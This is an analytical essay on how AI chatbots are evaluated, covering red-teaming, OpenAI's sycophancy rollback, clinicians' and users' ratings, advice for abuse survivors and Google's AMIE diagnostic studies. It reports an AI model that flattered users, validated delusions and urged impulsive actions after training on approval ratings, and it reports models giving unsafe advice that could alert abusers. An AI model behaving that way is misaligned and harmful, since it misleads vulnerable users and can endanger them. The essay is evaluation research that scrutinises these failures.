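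Ordinary use also exposed out-of-date information, a weakness that the red team had little reason to look for. In the meal planner's dialogues, annotators scored it at 5.12 for field testing and 3.35 for red-teaming. The difference was smaller for the TV application, and for the travel application the score was slightly higher for red-teaming.

The pilot was too small to estimate how often users would encounter a rare failure. If none of 19 people encounters a fault, the fault could still affect up to about 15% of users (at 95% confidence). The field testers were also partly standing in for real users, because NIST asked them to imagine that they wanted to plan a trip or a meal. A larger field test with people planning real trips would give better estimates. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run this kind of evaluation.

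Some of the red team's top scorers later tested office software in a separate exercise at a security conference. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the exercise found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail. The list is useful to developers, but it doesn't estimate how many users the failures would affect.

### Who counts as an expert

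A red team needs people who can cause failures and people who can recognise them, and these are often different people. Security specialists are practised at probing systems for weaknesses but may not know whether an answer is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues had this problem when crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs. A worker without knowledge of weapons or chemistry can't tell a working recipe from a useless one, and the researchers did not know which workers had that knowledge.

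Subject specialists can fill this gap, but only within their own field. Wan and colleagues found that a reviewer with programming experience could judge whether code would work, but might accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Weidinger and colleagues therefore had medical professionals judge the medical dialogues and fact-checkers judge those about publicly debated issues.

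They also counted experience of discrimination, not just professional knowledge, as expertise. This makes experts harder to distinguish from users, because the reviewers belonged to the groups that the output could hurt. The STAR results support using members of these groups as reviewers, at least for hate speech. They give less reason to require that attackers belong to the group, since matching attackers to the group did not significantly change how often they succeeded.

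Kennedy and colleagues argue more broadly for public red teams. They say that teams inside AI companies are often not diverse enough, and tend to favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might describe. This is plausible, and the mismatch between red-team topics and users' complaints in the STAR study partly supports it. But the ARIA pilot did not include a professional red team, so it can't show whether 457 volunteers find more serious faults than a dozen specialists, or different ones.

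Some organisations mix these groups. NORC, an American research organisation, tested a health chatbot with health communication researchers, technical staff, and non-technical staff who played lay users. They tried 28 prompts on safety, suitability for different audiences and reliability. The non-technical staff may have written more natural questions than a data scientist would, but they were still employees testing a product. A worried patient might leave out an important symptom or stop reading halfway through the answer, which an employee playing that patient might well not do.

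## OpenAI's reviews of ChatGPT: expert doubts, clinicians' ratings and user preferences

OpenAI can test a new version of ChatGPT on a small share of its real users to see how they react, and it also has staff and outside clinicians who judge the responses. In April 2025 the two kinds of evidence conflicted. The company trusted its users' reactions and released the new version, then withdrew it within days.

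### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to it on Friday, April 25, and began restoring an earlier version the following Monday. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. When a user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

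OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before launch. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to test its maths, coding, personality and so on. Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried the model in A/B tests, which compare how people react to two versions of a product.

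The A/B tests looked good and the offline evaluations generally did too, but none of the pre-launch checks specifically tracked sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred this version's responses to other candidates' and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

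Accounts differ on how close the testers came to identifying the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. On that account, the experts noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the model prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves without raising a formal objection.

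One correct warning is weak evidence that hands-on testing is reliable. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and if they doubted most updates, managers could learn little from this warning. The version that OpenAI restored may also have been flawed, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Vague warnings are also hard to act on when all the metrics look good. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, points out that testers can struggle to work out what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on their judgements feels risky.

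### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the product. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. The participants are real users with their own reasons for using ChatGPT, which is a big advantage over most user studies. But the test only measures how they react, so it doesn't show whether the advice was good.

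Flattery can improve these measures while making the advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Across the experiments, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return, so an A/B test would have favoured the sycophantic AI. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those whose AI took their side felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

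The comparison AI criticized what participants had done, so the gap between two ordinary versions of a chatbot may be smaller. But people can prefer flattery even when a neutral option is available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did often said it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

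More flattery does not always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. It gave correct answers 81.9% of the time when challenged, against 59.6% for the unmodified model, yet users found it less respectful and satisfying. But users did not rate the two versions with instructions to be sycophantic any higher than the unmodified model. The unmodified model was already fairly agreeable, which may be why more sycophancy did not improve its ratings.

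The preference for agreement also depends on who is asked and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined people's choices between pairs of responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. Among paid or recruited annotators in five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. In many cases where people preferred agreement, the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

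A weak preference can still matter when a company trains a model on it. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it used the same kind of rating that the model had partly been trained to increase.

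Average ratings also obscure rare harm. Suppose 20,000 people rate a response from each of two versions, and the old one gets 80% thumbs-up while a more flattering one gets 82%, but the flattering version encourages 20 of those people to stop taking a medicine they need. Even if all 20 gave it a thumbs-down, that would lower its rating by at most 0.1 percentage points, leaving it well above the old version's.

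In practice, many of the 20 might give a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. Most users who appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

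Users did help to expose the problem with the April update, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal ones complained right away that ChatGPT had become absurdly sycophantic. They could describe the problem in their own words, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow. So the failure came at least partly from what OpenAI had measured, not just from what users could notice.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. Some updates would go first to volunteers who could give direct feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. The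 sycophancy tests are probably the most useful of these changes, because they turn a vague worry into a number that managers can consider alongside the A/B results.

### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

Six months later OpenAI relied much more on experts. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For each of these three areas, the company wrote a detailed guide, called a taxonomy, to what such conversations look like and which responses are desired or undesired. For example, when a user describes a delusion, the model should respond with empathy but not affirm the belief.

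More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, advised on the approach or rated responses from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

OpenAI also published two other sets of results, which are easy to confuse with the clinicians' ratings:

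| | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, GPT-4o to new GPT-5 | Automated score: responses that complied, August GPT-5 to new GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real use, August GPT-5 to new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% | 80% |

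Judging by the automated scores, non-compliant responses fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, a larger drop in every area than the clinicians found. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The choice of test cases probably also explains part of the gap. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The older model was therefore bound to score poorly on those tests.

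The clinicians' cases were also deliberately difficult, so none of the test results show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The clinicians' percentages are relative, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 31% of responses, or from 10% to about 6%.

Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. How good that is depends on how common undesired responses were. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician rejected half the responses but only 0.19 if each rejected a fifth. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

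Clinicians are a good choice of reviewer here. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. Someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may well prefer a response that agrees with them. But the review didn't measure what happened to users afterwards, so it can't show whether the better-rated responses led more people to seek help.

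Users as a whole seemed less favorable toward GPT-5 than the clinicians were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder than its predecessor. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is consistent with the clinicians' ratings, because a response that challenges a delusion can be both safer and less popular.

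### Safety summaries

Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 failed to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes work on this problem. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can draw on in a later conversation. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create these notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

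Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to hurt his former wife. A week later, in a new conversation, he asks how to find out when someone finishes work. The question looks harmless on its own, and answering it would seem best. If ChatGPT has a note about the earlier conversation, it can refuse and try to calm him down.

In tests that imitated such high-risk situations across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, the company found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries.

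The summaries could still make a difference to safety despite that result. They are meant to affect only rare conversations, so users should have little reason to prefer either version in everyday chats. Testing user preferences only in high-risk conversations would not solve this problem, because the man in the example would probably prefer the answer that helps him find his former wife. An outside rater who saw only his second conversation might also choose that answer.

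The preference test is still a useful check that the summaries don't make ordinary responses worse. A false or irrelevant summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as suspicious, and the summaries scored lower for factuality (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance to safety (4.93). However, OpenAI doesn't say how many users took part or how large a preference it would have counted as meaningful. A comparison limited to people who had a summary but posed no danger would be a better test of this harm.

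### How descriptions change users' ratings

User ratings can also shift when the model stays the same. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, participants read a page that described their model accurately, as a more capable model or as a less capable one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

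Before using their model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, and the description made no significant difference. Changes in people's ratings were unrelated to the quality of their work, but were related to whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it.

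The descriptions also affected behaviour. On the acronym task, people with an inflated description sent the most messages, and Morabito and colleagues suggest that they kept asking for something the model was failing to deliver. Anyone who treats heavy use as a sign of quality, as a company might in an A/B test, could therefore be misled.

GPT-5 scored the finished work in the experiment, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), although the humans agreed with one another no better. With 162 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the description on quality. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from users or measuring their expectations. An A/B test hides the model's identity if users can't tell which version they have, but that would not have helped in April 2025, because flattery influences users even when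 they don't know which version they are using.

### Experts' biases and a company's own account

Expert testers have expectations too. OpenAI's model designers know they are trying a new version, and their job is to judge it against the company's written principles and their own taste. Clinicians have different biases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health messages without knowing which of four models had written each. They had first practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes.

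Even so, only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for making their limits clear. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so averaging their scores gives a number that matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

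A written taxonomy can reduce such disagreement by settling the question in advance, for instance by requiring the reminder. But the clinicians would then agree because they were following the same rule, which might still be wrong for users, so it matters who writes the rules. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explaining how it decided what behaviour is desirable, and questions how independent the clinicians are and whether they can influence decisions that affect revenue.

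OpenAI also chooses what to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's account of the April update is more credible than most because the company admits a serious mistake in it. But OpenAI also claims that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which makes the decision to launch look more excusable, and employees gave journalists a different story about this.

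OpenAI's post on the October review of sensitive conversations gives only totals and percentages, so readers cannot see which responses the clinicians rejected or judge for themselves whether those responses deserved rejection. For HealthBench, by contrast, OpenAI released physicians' individual judgements, which let other researchers find out how often the physicians disagreed and where.

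## Advice for abuse survivors: expert ratings beside survivors' ratings

OpenAI's clinicians rated responses to people in crisis, while its figures on user preferences came mostly from everyday chats, so comparing the two shows little about whether clinicians and users agree. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, had experts and abuse survivors judge answers to the same questions. Technology-facilitated abuse means using digital technology to monitor, harass or control someone, in this study a current or former partner. An abuser might install spyware on a partner's phone, hide a GPS tracker in her car or take over her email account.

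Ordinary security advice can be dangerous for abuse survivors. A survivor who removes spyware from her phone may alert the man who installed it and destroy the evidence that he did. Specialist clinics can help, but Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States, and many survivors look for help online instead.

### The questions and the models

Prakash and colleagues collected 431 questions from earlier research. Some were in survivors' own words, and others were descriptions of abuse that the researchers rewrote as questions. They then added 752 similar questions from Reddit and Quora. Of the 1,183 questions, 385 asked for technical help with technology-facilitated abuse involving an intimate partner. The researchers chose 193 of those, which together covered 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out. Rare kinds of abuse are therefore probably overrepresented, so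 the error rates don't show how often a typical survivor would get bad advice.

Fifty-four of the 193 questions looked as though an abuser might have asked them, for example to find spyware that works on a particular phone. The main results exclude these questions. All four models sometimes gave answers that could help an abuser.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were general-purpose. The other two, Ruth and Aimee, are chatbots for survivors of partner abuse, built on Claude and GPT respectively. Each model answered without follow-up questions, but their prompts differed. Prakash and colleagues told GPT-4o and Claude to prioritise the user's safety. They told Ruth and Aimee that the user was currently safe, and to "rest assured" that guidance would not put her at risk. Ruth's prompt added that nobody could monitor her device. A chatbot given these assurances has less reason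 to warn about spyware or retaliation, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Ruth and Aimee.

### How the experts rated the answers

Two researchers rated the answers. None of the study's five authors has experienced partner abuse, but two have formal training in supporting survivors and work with them directly.

For each question, the raters first agreed on authoritative sources, about three on average. These were usually organisations that support survivors, but for a question about a particular product they could include its manufacturer's documentation. The raters then judged accuracy and completeness as completely, partially or minimally satisfied, and safety as safe or not safe.

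Both raters coded the same 30 responses to check their agreement, and Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. The raters then divided the remaining responses, and each reviewed the other's ratings. The kappas are good, but the raters had already agreed on which sources to rely on. Another pair of experts might have chosen different sources and reached different verdicts.

The check shows little about how consistently the raters recognised inaccurate advice, because they agreed that all 30 responses were completely accurate. In the full results, however, 44% of GPT-4o's responses had accuracy problems, the lowest rate of the four models. At that rate, a random sample of 30 would contain about 13 such responses. Either the 30 responses in the check were unusually good or the raters became stricter later.

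### What the experts found

The experts rated 268 responses to questions that didn't appear to come from an abuser, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other models. They judged 86% of the responses imperfect, meaning they fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. The standard is strict because an otherwise good answer that omits one important detail counts as imperfect, as does an answer that could get someone hurt. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

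Two errors show why someone with specialist knowledge was needed:

- **VPNs against spyware.** The models recommended a virtual private network (VPN) in 21 cases where it would not help, including cases of spyware, account hijacking and online harassment. A VPN hides the user's internet address from the sites she visits, but spyware already on her phone can still record what she does there.
- **New passwords against harassment.** In 16 cases the models advised people to change their passwords to deal with online harassment. One person had asked what to do after an ex posted a pornographic video of her. New passwords would not remove it. The models often failed to mention StopNCII.org, which creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating platforms can find and remove copies.

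Many of the safety problems were omissions. The experts noted 88 cases where a response should have warned the survivor not to alert the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 where it should have warned that changes could make the abuse worse.

All of these models have since been replaced, but newer ones still make dangerous mistakes. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and another survivor-support chatbot, HopeChat, in September 2025. They judged that 19.6% of 250 responses contained damaging guidance, such as advice to reset a device without first considering evidence or the abuser's reaction. This doesn't show that models have become safer since Prakash's study, because the two studies used different questions and definitions of unsafe advice.

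### What the survivors rated

Prakash and colleagues did not ask the experts to rate actionability, which is how far a survivor can follow the advice and act on it. They argued that only people who have experienced this kind of abuse can judge it. They screened 1,133 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, without mentioning abuse, and identified 141 survivors from their descriptions of bad experiences with technology. The final sample had 114 people.

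Each survivor read five responses and rated how confident they would be in following the advice in each and how difficult following it would be. The options were "very" (3), "somewhat" (2), "slightly" (1) and "not at all" (0). The survey covered 45 questions with four models' answers to each, making 180 question–response pairs. Each pair received three or four ratings, for a total of 570.

Most survivors were at least somewhat confident about following the advice and expected little difficulty. Aimee, whose answers experts most often called unsafe, had the highest average confidence (2.35) and the lowest difficulty (0.83), although its lead over Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Ruth did worst on both, at 1.98 and 1.28.

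Ruth's low scores may partly reflect its standard introduction, which describes it as an AI with limitations and includes a request for a donation. Morabito and colleagues found that what people read about a model can change how they rate it.

The survivors were also predicting what they could do, often in response to someone else's problem. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, the research team's project page, proposes that evaluations examine what happens if the user follows the advice, which neither the expert ratings nor the survey measured.

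### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Prakash and colleagues found no significant difference between survivors' ratings of responses that experts considered perfect and their ratings of imperfect ones. Only 22 responses in this analysis were perfect: ten from GPT-4o, five each from Claude and Ruth, and two from Aimee. The 28 "model-response pairs" they report are probably comparisons between groups, not pairs of individual answers, because four models with a perfect and an imperfect group each make eight groups, which can be paired in 28 ways.

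The test could easily have missed a real difference, so its result doesn't show that survivors can't tell good advice from bad, or that expert-rated quality doesn't matter to them. Aimee's two perfect responses received between six and eight ratings in total. Given how much Aimee's ratings varied, a comparison with its imperfect responses would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points on the three-point range, which is larger than the 0.37-point gap in confidence between Aimee and Ruth. Survivors also agreed poorly with one another (an intraclass correlation below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes an average of three or four ratings even less reliable. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of perfect responses may explain the result.

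Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To support a claim that two groups of ratings are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. In a common version, described by Lakens (2017) in *Equivalence Tests*, researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about, then test whether they can rule out differences at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they can do so if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within those limits.

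Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 0.3 points, and two studies both find that perfect responses score 0.1 points higher. These figures are invented:

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.39 to 0.59 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Significant difference? | No | No |
| Practically equivalent? | Not shown | Yes |

Both studies would report "no significant difference", but only the large one would give good reason to think the ratings were similar. Prakash and colleagues did not report an equivalence test, and with 22 perfect responses they would probably have struggled to pass one.

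Even a successful equivalence test would not show that experts and survivors agreed, because they rated different qualities. A survivor could correctly rate advice to install a VPN as easy to follow, while an expert correctly rated it as wrong because a VPN does nothing about spyware. Secretly collecting evidence against a violent partner may be sound advice that is very hard to follow. To test agreement, researchers would need both groups to rate the same quality, such as whether following a response could provoke the abuser.

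### What each group noticed

The written comments are more informative than the comparison of scores. Experts and survivors sometimes objected to the same advice for different reasons:

| Advice | Experts' objection | Survivors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use a radio-frequency detector to find hidden devices | Largely ineffective | Expensive and technically complex |
| Change passwords | Does not stop online harassment, and may be impossible on shared accounts | Takes time, and new passwords are easy to forget |
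| Get a new phone or phone plan | Transferring old data may bring the spyware back | A partner who pays the bills may demand an explanation |

The expert criteria did not cover several of the survivors' concerns. Survivors commented on technical challenges 92 times, cost 43 times, and difficulty understanding or following the advice 36 times. They called responses overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which once gave a 692-word answer. The prompts for Ruth and Aimee both asked for as much detail as possible, but only seven of the comments were about Aimee, so the prompt can't fully explain the complaints about Ruth. Sixty-eight participants also raised emotional concerns, such as panic that would make it hard to think clearly.

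Meeting the experts' completeness criterion could make the length problem worse. The experts marked responses down for leaving out dozens of useful details, and adding them all would make the answers even longer. Prakash and colleagues suggest giving only the safety warnings relevant to the question, but they have not tested this with survivors.

The experts caught problems that most survivors could not be expected to see. The models often failed to mention that some spyware can survive a factory reset, an omission that readers would notice only if they already knew of the danger. The models also listed static on phone calls as a sign of spyware, which the researchers had not found reliable in their clinic work. Three models suggested GPS jammers, which are illegal in the United States, although they included cautions.

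Survivors did recognize danger, however. They raised the fear of escalation 72 times, and it was also one of the experts' main concerns. This is probably the risk they know best, since they have lived with it.

Experts can rate actionability if they define it more narrowly. Tabassum and colleagues called a response actionable if most of its technical guidance came with specific steps. Instructions for setting up a new phone plan could meet this definition even if the survivor's husband controls the money. Two coders applied the definition to 50 responses and agreed with a kappa of only 0.40, so even this narrower version was not easy for experts to judge.

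### Whether lay readers notice errors

Prakash and colleagues did not ask survivors whether the advice was correct. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked lay readers of medical advice a similar question. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no", and 44% of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group.

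In the most relevant of their three experiments, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Participants imagined that they were the patient:

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
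| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers. They were slightly more sceptical of these than of the high-accuracy answers. They still called the low-accuracy answers valid more often than they did the doctors' answers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" verdicts was labeled "low accuracy" even though no physician had called it inaccurate. The physicians also knew an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay readers accepted may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

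In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found lay readers better at spotting inaccurate advice. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about common complaints, five of which contained inaccurate advice. On average across those five, participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of responses, agreed in 23% and were neutral in the rest. For the accurate conversations, they agreed in 75% of responses. They also rated their trust in the inaccurate advice about two points lower on a seven-point scale.

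The two studies probably differ so much because they used different kinds of errors. Shekar and colleagues used answers that GPT-3 got wrong, or partly wrong, while trying to be helpful. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write inaccurate advice on purpose, which may have made the errors easier to spot. They also labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician's check. Their participants did best on heartburn (77% disagreed with the inaccurate advice) and a child's fever (71%), and worst on chest pain and on headaches with disturbed vision (both 42%). People may know more about heartburn and fever from experience, but the study used only one inaccurate conversation per complaint, so differences in wording could also explain the gap.

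Prior knowledge seems to help users spot mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who knew a lot about Italian comics and questioned a model until it made something up. In the same small check of conversations, two users chose the response with the most mistakes. A survivor who asks how to get spyware off her phone usually doesn't know that much about spyware, so advice to install a VPN would probably sound sensible to her.

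## AMIE: physicians and patients rating the same consultations

Prakash and colleagues asked experts and survivors about different qualities, so they could not test whether the two groups agreed. Google has come closer to such a test with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system built on its language models that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Physicians and either patients or actors playing patients rated the same AMIE consultations, and some of the questions on their rating forms matched.

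### The rating scales

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) took its questions from three sources. The first is the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), an exam for British doctors that assesses how well they take a medical history, explain things and deal with a patient's concerns. The second, Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice (PCCBP), comes from published advice on medical interviews and covers skills such as building a relationship and responding to emotions. The third is a questionnaire from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. Patients use it to give feedback on their own doctor, including whether the doctor was polite, listened and seemed trustworthy.

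In the AMIE studies, physicians complete the PACES and PCCBP items, and patients or actors complete the General Medical Council questionnaire. Both groups answer four PACES items: whether AMIE addressed the patient's concerns, checked the patient's understanding, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. Both also judge how well AMIE built a relationship with the patient, although the actors use a yes-or-no checklist.

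### The 2024 simulation

Tu and colleagues had 20 actors play 149 patients. For each role, the actor had two text chats in random order, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, without being told which was which. A specialist in the relevant field then rated both consultations, also without knowing who had conducted them.

The actors rated AMIE significantly above the physicians on 24 of 26 measures, and the specialists did so on 28 of 32. A later journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covers 159 scenarios and reports 25 of 26 for the actors and 30 of 32 for the specialists. Google then used a similar design to study follow-up care in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which had three chats about two days apart.

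The close match between the actors' and specialists' ratings is limited evidence that patients and physicians judge consultations alike. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, so they may have judged a consultation much as a specialist would. The physicians also had to consult by typing, which they rarely do with patients, so the actors and specialists could both have been reacting to the same stilted chats.

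### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician due to see the patient. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

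A physician supervised each chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient asked, if AMIE was upsetting the patient, or if there was a risk of harm. Supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the supervisor talked to the patient, corrected any errors and answered questions. Patients filled in their questionnaires only after this conversation, so their ratings may partly reflect the physician's reassurance.

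Eight internal medicine physicians served as clinical evaluators. Three of them rated each conversation separately, and Brodeur and colleagues used the median score. The evaluators knew from the questions on their form that they were rating an AI. All eight are also among the paper's authors, which is a reason for some caution about very high scores.

The scores were indeed very high:

| Shared item | Top score on the clinicians' form | Top score on the patients' form | Consultations given the top score by clinicians |
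|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing concerns | AMIE looked for concerns and tried to address them | "Does this perfectly" | 98 of 98 |
| Checking understanding | AMIE confirmed the patient's understanding | "Does this perfectly" | 96 of 98 |
| Empathy | "Extremely empathic" | "Does this perfectly" | 92 of 98 |
| Welfare | AMIE was respectful and ensured comfort, safety and dignity | The same | 96 of 98 |
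| Building a relationship | "Excellent" | "Excellent" | 85 of 98 |

Most patients also gave favourable ratings on all five items. But the clinicians' ratings were higher than the patients' on all four PACES items and tended to be higher on the relationship item too.

Patients were also mostly positive on the General Medical Council questionnaire, where unfavourable answers stayed below 10% on every question. They were less positive about trust, with fewer than half agreeing that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The clinicians' form had no equivalent questions.

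### What the medical records added

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or a very close one, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). This diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and first in 55.

The final diagnosis is a better check than another opinion about the transcript, but it is not fully independent of AMIE. In 35 cases it was only the treating clinician's judgement, without a test or a specialist's opinion, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis, so this problem is unlikely to explain most of the result.

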